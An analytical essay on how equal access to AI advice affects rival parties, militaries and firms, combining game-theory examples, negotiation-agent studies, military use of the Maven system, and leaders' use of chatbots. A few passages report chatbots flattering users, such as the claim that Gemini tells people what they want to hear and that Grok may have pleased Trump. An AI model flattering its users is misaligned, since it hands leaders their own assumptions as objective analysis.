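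Training with the same programs may also make rivals more alike. The 2023 study links the improvement to novel moves, but another paper, cited in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), concludes that AI has advanced knowledge of the game while reducing diversity. Both can be true if the moves are new compared with the 1990s and most professionals have adopted the same ones. A Go player loses little by being predictable, because both players can see the whole board, but the small party would lose more because its best plan works only while the governing party doesn't expect it.

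Profit from forecasting depends even more on who else has help. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by betting on a prediction market, which is far from typical. FutureSearch's portfolio of $100,000 gained 6% between June and September. These profits came from people on the other side of the bets. If everyone used an equally good forecaster, prices would already reflect its predictions and nobody could profit from knowing them. The forecasts would still be useful for decisions, since a farmer who knows a drought is likely can plant a different crop even if all her neighbours know it too.

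The chance to profit before others catch up affects who buys first. Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of Preseen, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. He expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little for ordinary people without expensive tools. Veselovsky has a product to sell, and Liang won the Metaculus Cup cheaply, which counts against Veselovsky's prediction. But a cheap system that forecasts as accurately as an expensive one may still lose money to it if the expensive one bets a minute earlier.

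When both sides have help, the side with better help usually does better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over the price of 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller against each other and against themselves, for up to 30 rounds per product. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3 kept prices highest as a seller and got the largest discounts as a buyer, while the old GPT-3.5 did worst overall.

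As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, partly because GPT-3.5 sold at thin margins. o3 got the best prices but closed fewer deals than average, which reduced its income. The choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, but when it was the buyer, sellers' results differed by up to 14.9 points. If that pattern holds in real shops, shops will gain more from upgrading their agents than customers will.

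Half of the models in that experiment date from before 2025, and GPT-3.5 and o3 are more than two years apart. Rivals in 2026 are more likely to use models that are a few months apart. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over supply contracts in which each side could have private information. Pairs using flagship models achieved 98.9% of the total gains available from a deal, compared with 96.4% for mid-tier models and 91.0% for basic ones. These figures measure the two sides' combined gains, not how they divided them, so we can't compare them with the profits in the older study. They do suggest that weak models miss some of the gains both sides could have shared.

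A newer model may also fail to use an advantage it has. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted from a deal with several parts. The agents reasoned about this information accurately, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it valued without asking for something they valued in return. The opening offers influenced the final agreement more than either side's real priorities did. Requiring agents to state a trade before each offer made them look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

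An adviser with the same weakness could tell the small party exactly what the governing party fears, then recommend a pact that gives the governing party everything it wants. A party with an experienced negotiator would notice the mistake. So for now the better-staffed party may gain more even from identical models, as in Kenya, though developers could well fix the problem in later models.

All of these agents acted for their users instead of advising them. A user who only gets advice can still refuse to make an offer that looks bad, so the experiments are better evidence about delegation than about advice. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews the early research and finds that less capable agents lose in predictable ways. It mentions two proposed remedies, a basic service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability.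 The credentials might protect shoppers, who can take their business elsewhere. They wouldn't protect the small party, which has to deal with the governing party however good its adviser is.

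## What equal planning does when resources and information are unequal

Suppose developers fix that weakness, and both parties in the election example get the same excellent adviser, the same computing budget and equally capable staff. They now plan equally well, but the governing party still has more money and better information. Game theorists can calculate exactly how much those advantages matter in some simple contests.

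### The value of a game

In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. Two parties dividing ten districts are in effect playing one, because every district that one party wins is a district the other doesn't. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey of such contests, start from a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann:

V = max over *s* of min over *t* of U(*s*, *t*) = min over *t* of max over *s* of U(*s*, *t*).

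Here *s* is the small party's strategy, *t* is the governing party's, and U is the average number of districts the small party wins. The small party can guarantee itself an average of V districts, the value of the game, whatever the governing party does, and the governing party can prevent it from averaging more.

Perfect play can't lead to two different values. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu, 2017) gives a short proof. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Suppose, for example, that one equilibrium gave the small party three districts and another gave it two. Now let the small party play its strategy from the first equilibrium against the governing party's strategy from the second. The small party must get at least three districts, or the governing party would have gained by switching in the first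 equilibrium. It must also get at most two, or the small party would have gained by switching in the second. These requirements contradict each other, so the two equilibria can't both exist.

When both sides play perfectly, the rules and the starting position determine the average result. A chess player who starts without her queen is still at a disadvantage if both players get perfect advice.

### A contest over ten districts

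The Colonel Blotto game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the small party has 50 units of campaign money and the governing party has 100. Each secretly divides its money among ten equally valuable districts. Whichever party spends more in a district wins it, ties go to the governing party, and unspent money is worthless.

If both parties spread their money evenly, the governing party outspends the small one by 10 to 5 in all ten districts and wins them all. If the governing party splits its money this way out of habit and the small party knows it, the small party can spend 12.5 in each of four districts and win those four. It can't win a fifth, because beating 10 in five districts would cost more than its whole budget of 50.

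But a party that always concentrates on the same four districts is predictable too. The governing party could match it there with 50 units and use the other 50 to win the remaining six. So when both parties plan well, they have to choose their amounts partly at random. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) describes the best allocations for this game and for a variant in which unspent money keeps its value. With these budgets, the governing party spends a random amount between 0 and 20 in each district, with every amount equally likely. The small party has a 50% chance of skipping each district and otherwise also spends a random amount between 0 and 20.

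It is easy to check that neither party can do better:

- If the small party spends *b* in a district, it has a *b*/20 chance of winning there. Over all ten districts, that comes to 50/20 = 2.5 wins, however it divides its 50 units.
- If the governing party spends *b* in a district, it wins there with probability 1/2 + *b*/40. Over all ten, that comes to 5 + 100/40 = 7.5 wins, however it divides its 100.

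Spending more than 20 in one district only wastes money. The small party's expected share is therefore 25%.

The difficult part is that the random amounts must add up to exactly 50 or 100 every time. The mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921, but nobody had a general solution for unequal budgets and three or more equal battlefields until Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*. If X is the weaker side's budget, Y the stronger side's and *n* the number of battlefields, the weaker side's expected share is

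X / (2Y), as long as 2/*n* < X/Y ≤ 1.

The condition comes from Roberson (2010), *Errata*, which corrected a small error in the original. Here X/Y is 0.5 and 2/*n* is 0.2, so the formula applies and gives 50/200, or 25%. When the budget gap is wider, the weaker side does worse than this formula suggests. With 15 units against 100, for example, the corrected theorem gives it 6.7% instead of 7.5%. With 10 against 100, the governing party can match its opponent's entire budget in every district, so the small party wins nothing however good its adviser is.

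| Who plans well | Districts the small party wins on average |
|---|---|
| Neither party | 0 |
| Only the governing party | 0 |
| Only the small party | 4 |
| Both parties | 2.5 |

The effect of advice for everyone on the small party therefore depends on who was planning badly before. If neither party was planning well, the small party goes from no districts to 2.5, half of what equal budgets would give it, because the governing party can no longer count on it to be predictable. People who expect AI advice to help underdogs may be thinking of badly organised ones like this. But if the small party already had a brilliant organiser and the governing party was complacent, the small party loses 1.5 districts when both get advice. Good planning used to make up for some of the money it lacked, and now its opponent can plan just as well.

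The game also makes it less worrying that rivals may use the same model. Even if the governing party knows exactly how its opponent's adviser chooses amounts, it can do no better than 7.5 districts as long as it can't see the amounts themselves. An adviser that recommends the same fixed plan to everyone who describes the same situation would be much more dangerous to a weak side.

Planning matters this much partly because the higher spender takes the whole district. Paarporn and Marden also describe contests in which a side that spends *x* against *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If both parties spread their money evenly under that rule, the small one would have a one-in-three chance in every district and would win 3.3 districts on average. Neither could do better by spending unevenly, because extra money in any one district brings smaller and smaller gains. The small party would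 do better than in the Blotto game, and a strategic adviser would add nothing to the obvious plan. If elections work more like this, people who say that a lack of good planning seldom limits power are largely right about elections.

### What a side gains by knowing more

In the Blotto game, both parties know what each district is worth. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) study a version in which only the weaker side knows these values. They use a variant called General Lotto, which is easier to solve because each side has to stay within its budget only on average.

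Suppose the two parties are competing for three districts, and one is worth more than the others, perhaps because its winner will chair the housing committee. The small party knows which one it is, while the governing party thinks each is equally likely. The small party again has half as much money. If neither party knew, the small party would expect to win 25% of the total value. If the other two districts are worth almost nothing, knowing raises its share to about two-thirds, because it can spend all its money on the valuable district while the governing party has to spread its money across all three. If the other two are each worth half as much as the main one, its share rises only to 35%.

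Buying information can also leave the small party worse off. If the lesser districts are worth 90% as much as the main one and the small party spends a fifth of its budget to find out which district is the main one, its share falls to 21%, lower than if it had not bought the information. Paarporn and colleagues find that with only two districts, information always helps the weaker side but never gets it more than half of the total value.

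They don't work out what happens when the richer side is also better informed, as is usual in the election example. The small party may know things the governing party doesn't, such as which housing estate has just begun a rent strike. A shared AI model can help either party use such facts, but it can't supply them unless they have become public.

Hiding one's plans is valuable too. Paarporn and Marden consider a side that publicly commits part of its resources before the contest starts. If the small party commits 20 of its 50 units this way, its share in the Lotto version of the ten-district contest falls from 25% to about 19%, because its opponent can plan around them. A tool that lets the governing party find out where the small party has hired halls and printed leaflets would have a similar effect. The small party could use the same tool on the governing party, but it has less money to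 exploit what it finds.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Private information also makes bargaining harder. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen even though they are costly. If both sides expect fighting to destroy things they value, there should be some settlement that each would prefer to war. One of his main explanations for why they may fail to reach it is that leaders have private information about their own strength and determination, and can get better terms by misrepresenting it.

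The same logic applies to less violent conflicts. Suppose neither party wins a majority and they have to divide a housing fund of 100 million. If they can't agree, another election will cost each of them 10 million. The small party says a wealthy donor has promised to pay for its next campaign. If this is true, the party would win control of 60 million after a new election, or 50 million after costs. If it is false, the party would win 30 million, or 20 million after costs.

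The governing party can make one final offer. If it knew the truth, it would offer 50 million if the donor exists and 20 million if not, and there would be no election. But it may know only that the donor exists with probability *p*. An offer of 50 million always succeeds and leaves the governing party with 50 million. An offer of 20 million leaves it with 80 million if there is no donor. If there is one, the small party refuses, and the governing party ends up with 30 million after costs. On average, the low offer leaves it with 80 − 50*p* million, which is more than 50 million whenever *p* is below 0.6.

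With *p* at 0.4, a perfect adviser would therefore tell the governing party to make the low offer and accept a 40% chance of an election that wastes 20 million between the two parties. Both parties can calculate perfectly and still end up in an election they would have paid to avoid. The small party's adviser can't prevent this by telling the governing party about the donor, because a party without a donor would make the same claim. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* makes this point about weak states, whose incentive to bluff makes talk uninformative.

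Bluffing can also protect a weak side. If the governing party thinks *p* is 0.7, it offers 50 million, and a small party with no donor gets 30 million more than its strength would justify. The small party would lose that money if anything exposed its bluff. Better analysis of donation records would make wasteful elections less common, but some of the savings would come at the expense of weak parties that used to be mistaken for strong ones.

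Organisations would probably respond to automated analysis of public sources by hiding more, as Forethought expects. Forethought also points out that information is often most hidden where analysis would be most valuable. The small party might stop putting its volunteer numbers online, or publish flattering ones for the governing party's model to find. But concealment takes staff and discipline, and it is harder for a party that recruits volunteers in public and has to tell them where to go than for a ministry that can classify its documents. Automated analysis of public information could therefore leave the public knowing more about small organisations than about large ones, unless the law requires large ones to publish.

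### Data and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why equal forecasting ability could make other inequalities matter more. They apply an argument from economics to armies. When the price of something falls, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper cars make roads more valuable. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, so it raises the value of good data and clear judgement. Georgia Tech's account of the article lists four parts of a decision: data about the situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about which action best fits the decision-maker's goals and values, and the action itself.

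The governing party's ministries may hold years of records on rent arrears and housing complaints that nobody had time to study. If the law allows it or nobody stops them, the ministries can use a cheap model to turn these records into a street-by-street estimate of who is angry enough to change their vote. The small party has the same model but not the records. The records gave the governing party hardly any advantage before either party had the model, so giving both parties the same tool has made them less equal. Publishing the records in anonymous form might help the small party more than another year's subscription to the best model.

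Judgement, in this sense, includes deciding what outcomes are worth. Suppose one campaign plan would win the small party 2.5 seats on average, while another would win it one seat and a 50% chance of frightening the government into adopting its rent policy. A model can estimate the seats and the probability. Which plan is better depends on how much the party cares about rents compared with seats, and its members may disagree about that.

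As data and judgement become more valuable, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rivals to attack them. A party might steal or corrupt its opponent's polls, or try to mislead the person who sets the opponent's goals. The subtitle of their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), calls human judgement both "an organizational strength and a strategic liability". They expect wars involving AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy, and they doubt that AI will produce rapid robotic wars or decisive shifts in military power. Their forecast is quite different from Amodei's war between humans and mice, though he had far more capable systems in mind.

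Their argument about data has held up better than their argument about judgement. No improvement in models will give the small party its opponent's unpublished polls. But they were writing about statistical prediction, before chatbots could propose and defend a whole campaign. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best models were already better than most people at ranking business ideas, a task many would have called judgement a few years ago. It is harder to let a model decide what a party should want, since the model would need to learn that from the members.

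### Tools that everyone can buy

In management, proponents of the resource-based view of the firm argue that a company can't get a lasting advantage from something its competitors can also buy. The advantage has to come from something valuable, rare and hard to copy, such as a trusted brand or a team that has worked together for years. If every car manufacturer uses the same forecasting software, most of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices, or to the software's supplier. Each manufacturer still has to buy the software, because it would fall behind without it.

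On this view, AI advice that everybody can buy should leave the distribution of power roughly as it was. In the Blotto formula, this holds if advice makes every unit of money twice as effective for both parties, since the small party's share is then 100/(2 × 200), still 25%. If the advice is instead worth the same fixed amount to each party, such as the work of a campaign staff that would have cost 50 units, the contest becomes 100 against 150 and the small party's share rises to 33%. If the governing party's records let it triple the value of its money while the small party only doubles its own, the small party's share falls to 17%.

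So a tool that everyone can buy may still widen or narrow the gap between rivals. The strongest objection to the management argument is that buyers rarely benefit equally from the same tool, as the trial in Kenya suggested. Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning supports this objection, because the data and judgement that make a tool's predictions useful are rare and hard to copy. A defender of the management argument could fairly reply that the advantage then comes from the data and judgement, not from the tool. But the small party still loses more districts after both sides buy the tool than it did before.

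A head start is a more serious problem in politics than in business. A shop that gets better software a year before its competitors will do well until they catch up. A governing party with the same head start could make its advantage permanent by rewriting the election law.

### Alliances and changes of contest

All of these calculations assume two sides, fixed rules and, except in the bargaining example, a zero-sum contest. Politics often has none of these. In the quarrel over the housing fund, the parties could together save 20 million by avoiding an election, so advice that helped them settle could make both better off even if the governing party remained much stronger. The standard Blotto game is also scored by the number of districts won, but a party often needs a majority of them, and winning 2.5 out of ten may give it no influence. According to Paarporn and Marden, researchers have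 found exact optimal strategies for majority contests only with three battlefields, so a party competing in ten districts would have to use an approximation.

Weak parties can also work together, sometimes in ways that look foolish at first. Suppose two small parties compete against the governing party in separate groups of ten districts. The first has 40 units, the second has 1, and the governing party has 100. In the Lotto version of the game, the governing party does best by sending about 86 units against the first party and 14 against the second. On average, the first party then wins 2.3 districts and the second wins 0.4. If the first party publicly gives the second 5 units, the second becomes a bigger threat, so the governing party moves about 15 units from the first contest to the second. The first party now wins 2.5 districts despite having fewer units, and the second wins 1.0.

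Paarporn and Marden report that such alliances, in which both the giver and the receiver gain, exist for a range of budgets. A party can also sometimes gain by publicly conceding some districts, because its opponent then moves money elsewhere, but it never gains in this model by discarding money. An adviser that found such plans could help small parties a good deal, probably more than it would help a large party with nobody to ally with. However, the governing party in this model can only move its money around. A real governing party could offer the second party a ministry in return for refusing the gift, and its own adviser might well suggest this.

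A weak side can do better still if it finds a contest with different rules. Suppose the government passes a law postponing the election, and a defeat in any one of ten courts would block it. Each side spends its money on lawyers, and the side that spends more in a court wins there. The government has to win all ten cases, while the small party needs only one, so the party does best to put its whole budget into a single court chosen at random. Paarporn and Marden give the defender's chance of winning such a contest as X/(2nY), where X is the defender's budget, Y is the attacker's, n is the number of courts, and X is less than nY. If the government has 100 units and the party has 50, the government keeps its law only 10% of the time. It would need 500 units for an even chance.

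Attackers with worse motives have the same advantage over anyone who has to protect every hospital or power station. The government may also be able to overcome its disadvantage by first passing a law that sends all election cases to a single court. It would then need to win only once, and with the same 100 units against 50, its chance of keeping the postponement would rise from 10% to 75%.

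## How governments, militaries and companies use AI advice

Calculations like these assume that a party can carry out whatever plan its adviser recommends. Real organisations often can't, for reasons that a better plan wouldn't fix. For example, the governing party's best reply to a concentrated campaign may be to move money into three districts by Friday, but the treasurer may want a committee meeting first, and one of the three candidates may have fallen out with headquarters.

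### The argument that planning is seldom the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known general argument that AI will change society slowly. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and its effects. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when developers build it, so individuals and institutions have many chances to shape the result. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

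In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference talk, Narayanan divides the path from invention to use into stages. A language model is an invention, and a programming tool built on it is a product. People then have to adopt the product and, in the slowest stage, change their organisations, laws and norms to suit it. He compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the factory around the new power source, which took decades.

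Applied to strategic advice, the argument is that power usually depends on things a planner can't supply: people to carry out the plan, allies who agree to it and a public that accepts it. Some arithmetic shows when this is right. Suppose a campaign decision takes the governing party ten weeks, two to work out what to do and eight to get ministers to agree, find the money and print the leaflets. A model that did the planning instantly would reduce the total to eight weeks. In general, if planning takes up a share *f* of the time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

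1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. With *f* at 0.2, that can never exceed 1.25, however good the model. With *f* at 0.9, a model that plans ten times as fast makes the whole process more than five times as fast. The small party, whose six staff can agree on something over lunch, is probably closer to the second case.

The formula covers only speed, and a plan can be better without being faster. The argument is also weaker for actors that already have people to carry out their orders, because planning is more likely to be what limits them. A small party with a brilliant plan still lacks volunteers, but a governing party with a majority can pass its three bills on election law as soon as somebody thinks of them. People who fear concentrated power worry most about actors that already have this capacity.

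Showing that AI advice has already made a difference requires evidence that people used AI, that it changed their decisions, and that the new decisions were better than the ones they would otherwise have made. Most public reports show only that people used AI.

### Maven and the war in Iran

Military targeting looks like the strongest counterexample to the view that institutions adopt AI slowly. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on a program called the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. If the officials are right, AI influenced decisions about what to attack as well as saving analysts time.

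The data company Palantir builds Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes how the system puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. An officer can select a box, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Anthropic's Claude was the system's language model.

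Several published figures for its speed measure different things. The Washington Post reported the most famous one, which covers the first day of the war, and The News International republished the story as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) took a later daily rate from CSIS. The White House published a total in April. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* gives the largest figure and attributes it to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who spoke to Wired.

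| Origin of the figure | Targets | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | About 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours |
| CSIS | 300 to 500 a day | Pace of strikes after three weeks |
| White House | Over 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day | Targets struck |
| Official quoted by Wired | Over 5,000 a day | "Targeting output" |

At 5,000 a day, US forces would have struck 190,000 targets in 38 days, nearly 15 times the White House total. CSIS's account suggests where the number came from. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official from the same agency said that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added another fivefold increase. Before Maven, the military could handle somewhat under 100 targets a day, and multiplying 100 by 10 and by 5 gives 5,000. So the figure is probably an estimate of how many targets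 the system could process, but Savage Minds repeats it as what the military actually did during the war.

The actual pace of the strikes fits the view that planning is seldom the limiting factor, more so than the headlines suggest. The military struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and then averaged a third of that per day with the same software, so something other than planning must have slowed it, perhaps a shortage of aircraft, missiles or targets worth hitting. Planners can also prepare the opening day of a war months ahead, so the first day's total is weak evidence of how fast they were working.

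Maven seems to have made analysts much faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that before this technology, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By the formula above, a tool that gathers data ten times as fast would make the whole job nearly eight times as fast. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The gain in these exercises came mostly from removing clerical work, since analysts had not lacked ideas about what to do with the data.

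Choosing targets is also different from strategy. An officer using Maven decides which building to hit and with what. Strategy includes deciding whether to go to war with Iran, what would count as winning, and how Iran would respond, and no public account shows that AI settled any of these questions. The closest evidence concerns battle planning, which falls between targeting and strategy. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An unnamed source told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", a quote repeated by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. The source gave no example of a plan that was better as a result.

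There is even less evidence that the war went better because of Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how it had performed. The number of targets struck does not measure success, and some of the targets were mistakes. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing over 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times reported that investigators held the United States responsible. Old data may have been to blame, because the building had once been part of a military complex. Defense One (2026) warned that the Pentagon's push for faster AI could overwhelm its planners' ability to check such data. The claim that AI contributed to this strike remains unproven.

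Narayanan and Kapoor could also point to how long Maven took. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, Google left it the following year after employee protests, and the deputy secretary of defense made the system a permanent budget item only in March 2026. By then it had perhaps 80,000 users, according to CSIS's extrapolation. But an organisation can spend nine years adopting a tool and then use it to fight a war within a day. Slow adoption therefore protects rivals less than it seems to if they can't see how far it has progressed.

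### Staff work and Chinese planning tools

Elsewhere in the same department, Pentagon staff write papers, make charts, brief superiors and coordinate between offices. Canter (2026), who has done this work himself, thinks these duties are essentially the same as in 1956 (*Automating the Action Officer*, in the defence magazine War on the Rocks).

Canter divides the work into five stages. Someone issues a task, sometimes verbally and only half formed. The agency assigns it to an officer, who analyses the problem, produces a paper or options, and then sees the decision through to completion. He is confident that agencies can automate much of this, but thinks they lack the shared concepts and guidance to do so at scale. If they automate unevenly, teams that depend on one another will work at very different speeds, so one office might draft its options in an hour and then wait three weeks for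 the lawyers. If they automate too much, officers may lose the ability to think critically, and nobody will be clearly accountable for the result.

This is only one officer's experience, but it is the best recent support for the view that institutions are the bottleneck. It also fits what happened with Maven. Targeting is repetitive and relies on sensor data, and an officer can quickly see whether an image is labeled correctly. Staff work on strategy, by contrast, starts with an ambiguous question and ends when enough people agree on an answer.

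Chinese military researchers have published ambitious plans for using AI in this kind of work, but it is hard to tell what became of them. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), Reuters described ChatBIT, a model based on an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama. The team that built it included members of the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy. They adapted it to process intelligence and help with operational decisions, and said they would later explore using it for strategic planning and command decisions. They didn't say whether the army had put it into service.

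*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) reports a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their system, which ran on DeepSeek's model, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. But running more scenarios doesn't correct a mistaken idea of how the enemy behaves.

Both projects support part of the hopeful view, since they show that an army can build planning tools from published models without a supplier's permission. But they don't show that a Chinese commander has changed a plan because of such a tool.

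### Presidents and their chatbots

A head of government can skip all five of Canter's stages by typing a question. The most discussed case comes from the TIME article *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026). *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, about his presidency and legacy while Musk was visiting the Oval Office. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok's answer described Maduro as a dictator whom most people disliked and predicted that many of them would welcome his fall. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

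This is good evidence that a president asked a chatbot a strategic question, but not that the answer influenced him. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked, and The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

The celebrations also don't show that Grok is a good adviser. An honest analyst would probably have predicted them because Maduro was unpopular, but a flatterer would have predicted them too because Trump seemed to want to hear it, so the correct prediction doesn't show which kind of adviser Grok is. Trump could learn more from a question on which Grok gave an answer he didn't want to hear.

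The clearest report of a chatbot influencing a military decision involves an error. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) describes a letter from two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, citing reporting that a US intelligence report based on a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and they wrote that this "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Raskin and Garcia are political opponents of the president, but if the reporting is right, the error got through an intelligence agency, which should act as a check on bad advice.

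In South Korea, the president and opposition politicians consulted the same chatbot, Google's Gemini, about the same dispute. President Lee Jae Myung had invited the heads of two agencies, one that investigates serious crimes and one that prosecutes them, to attend Cabinet meetings. Critics objected that the agencies might one day have to investigate his own government. In October 2026 Lee posted a reply headed "I asked Gemini", with the chatbot's answer that excluding the two officials would contradict the law that puts their agencies under the president. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then asked Gemini too. One got the answer that regular attendance by the head of the investigation agency was inappropriate, and another that attendance could make the agencies look less independent.

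These answers don't all contradict each other, since something can be legal and still look bad. Lee had asked about the law, while his critics had asked about trust. One critic, Na Kyung-won, said Lee got a biased answer because he asked a biased question. Another, Park Soo-young, said it was well known that Gemini tells people what they want to hear if they press it, according to Segye Ilbo's *이준석 “대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸면 되지 않나” 한동훈 “제미나이 할아버지를 데려와도 안 돼”*. Both sides had equal access to the same model, which gave them better-sounding arguments for what they already believed, and neither appears to have changed its mind.

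Lee had probably decided long before he consulted Gemini, because he had been calling for such officials to attend since January. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"* reports that he later wrote that he had cited Gemini to show his critics how elementary their mistake was, not out of ignorance. He therefore used the model to persuade others rather than to get advice. He may rely on AI more for other work. Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

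Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Bacon told princes to hide their inclinations from their counsellors for much the same reason. A leader who types her own questions will find this difficult, because her wording often reveals her inclination.

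In September 2026, the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, proposed that governments build AI into their own operations rather than leave leaders to use chatbots individually, The National reported. AI systems at the centre of government would identify threats and simulate the likely effects of a policy before anyone commits to it. Departments would share data more easily, and governments would keep a record of past decisions and the lessons from them. Elected politicians would still set priorities and choose which risks to accept.

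A shared system could reduce the problem Yarhi-Milo describes if officials with different views wrote the questions and the whole Cabinet saw the same answers. It would be less useful if the prime minister's office controlled the simulator and showed ministers only the runs it liked. The proposals are still plans, so they don't yet provide evidence that simulation improves policy. They also call for secure shared data and more capable institutions, which is close to what Narayanan would expect a government to need before AI helped it much.

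### What companies report

Companies should be easier to assess because they measure profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

This result would be expected if institutions are the bottleneck, because a manager can buy an agent in a day but may need years to reorganise a department around it. Another possible explanation is that some companies couldn't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed that year. Competition may also have forced companies to pass the gains on to customers, as the resource-based view of the firm predicts when every rival can buy the same tool. Even with a flat share, the 37% could be making more from AI than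 they did before.

The survey provides little evidence about strategic advice. Most agents write software, answer customers or process documents, and a company may not count it as AI use when its chief executive asks a chatbot whether to buy a competitor. McKinsey also advises companies on both strategy and AI, so it has a commercial interest in how they interpret the gap.

### Whether people follow the advice

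Experiments can show whether advice changed a decision, not only whether people consulted it, because researchers know what people would have decided without the advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants got advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer.

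The participants' reliance on AI depended on their knowledge of it, their confidence in themselves and the difficulty of the task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. A minister who has used a chatbot for three months may therefore be more prone to this bias than one who has never tried it. But the participants were members of the public, without the training officers get, and their task, judging whether an aircraft was hostile, had a more definite answer than most strategic questions do.

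A test on executives comes closer to strategic advice. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders report asking more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Each made a private forecast, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and then revised it. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more overconfident, and made worse final predictions than the group that had talked to colleagues.

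The advice clearly made these forecasts worse. One likely reason is that a colleague will say that a share price looks too high to last, whereas a chatbot's long, fluent analysis may leave the executive feeling that she has already considered the objections. However, the experiment concerned a single company during a boom, and the chatbots of that time were much worse forecasters than the systems that now win forecasting tournaments. Better models should reduce the errors, but they may increase the overconfidence, because people will have better reasons to trust them.

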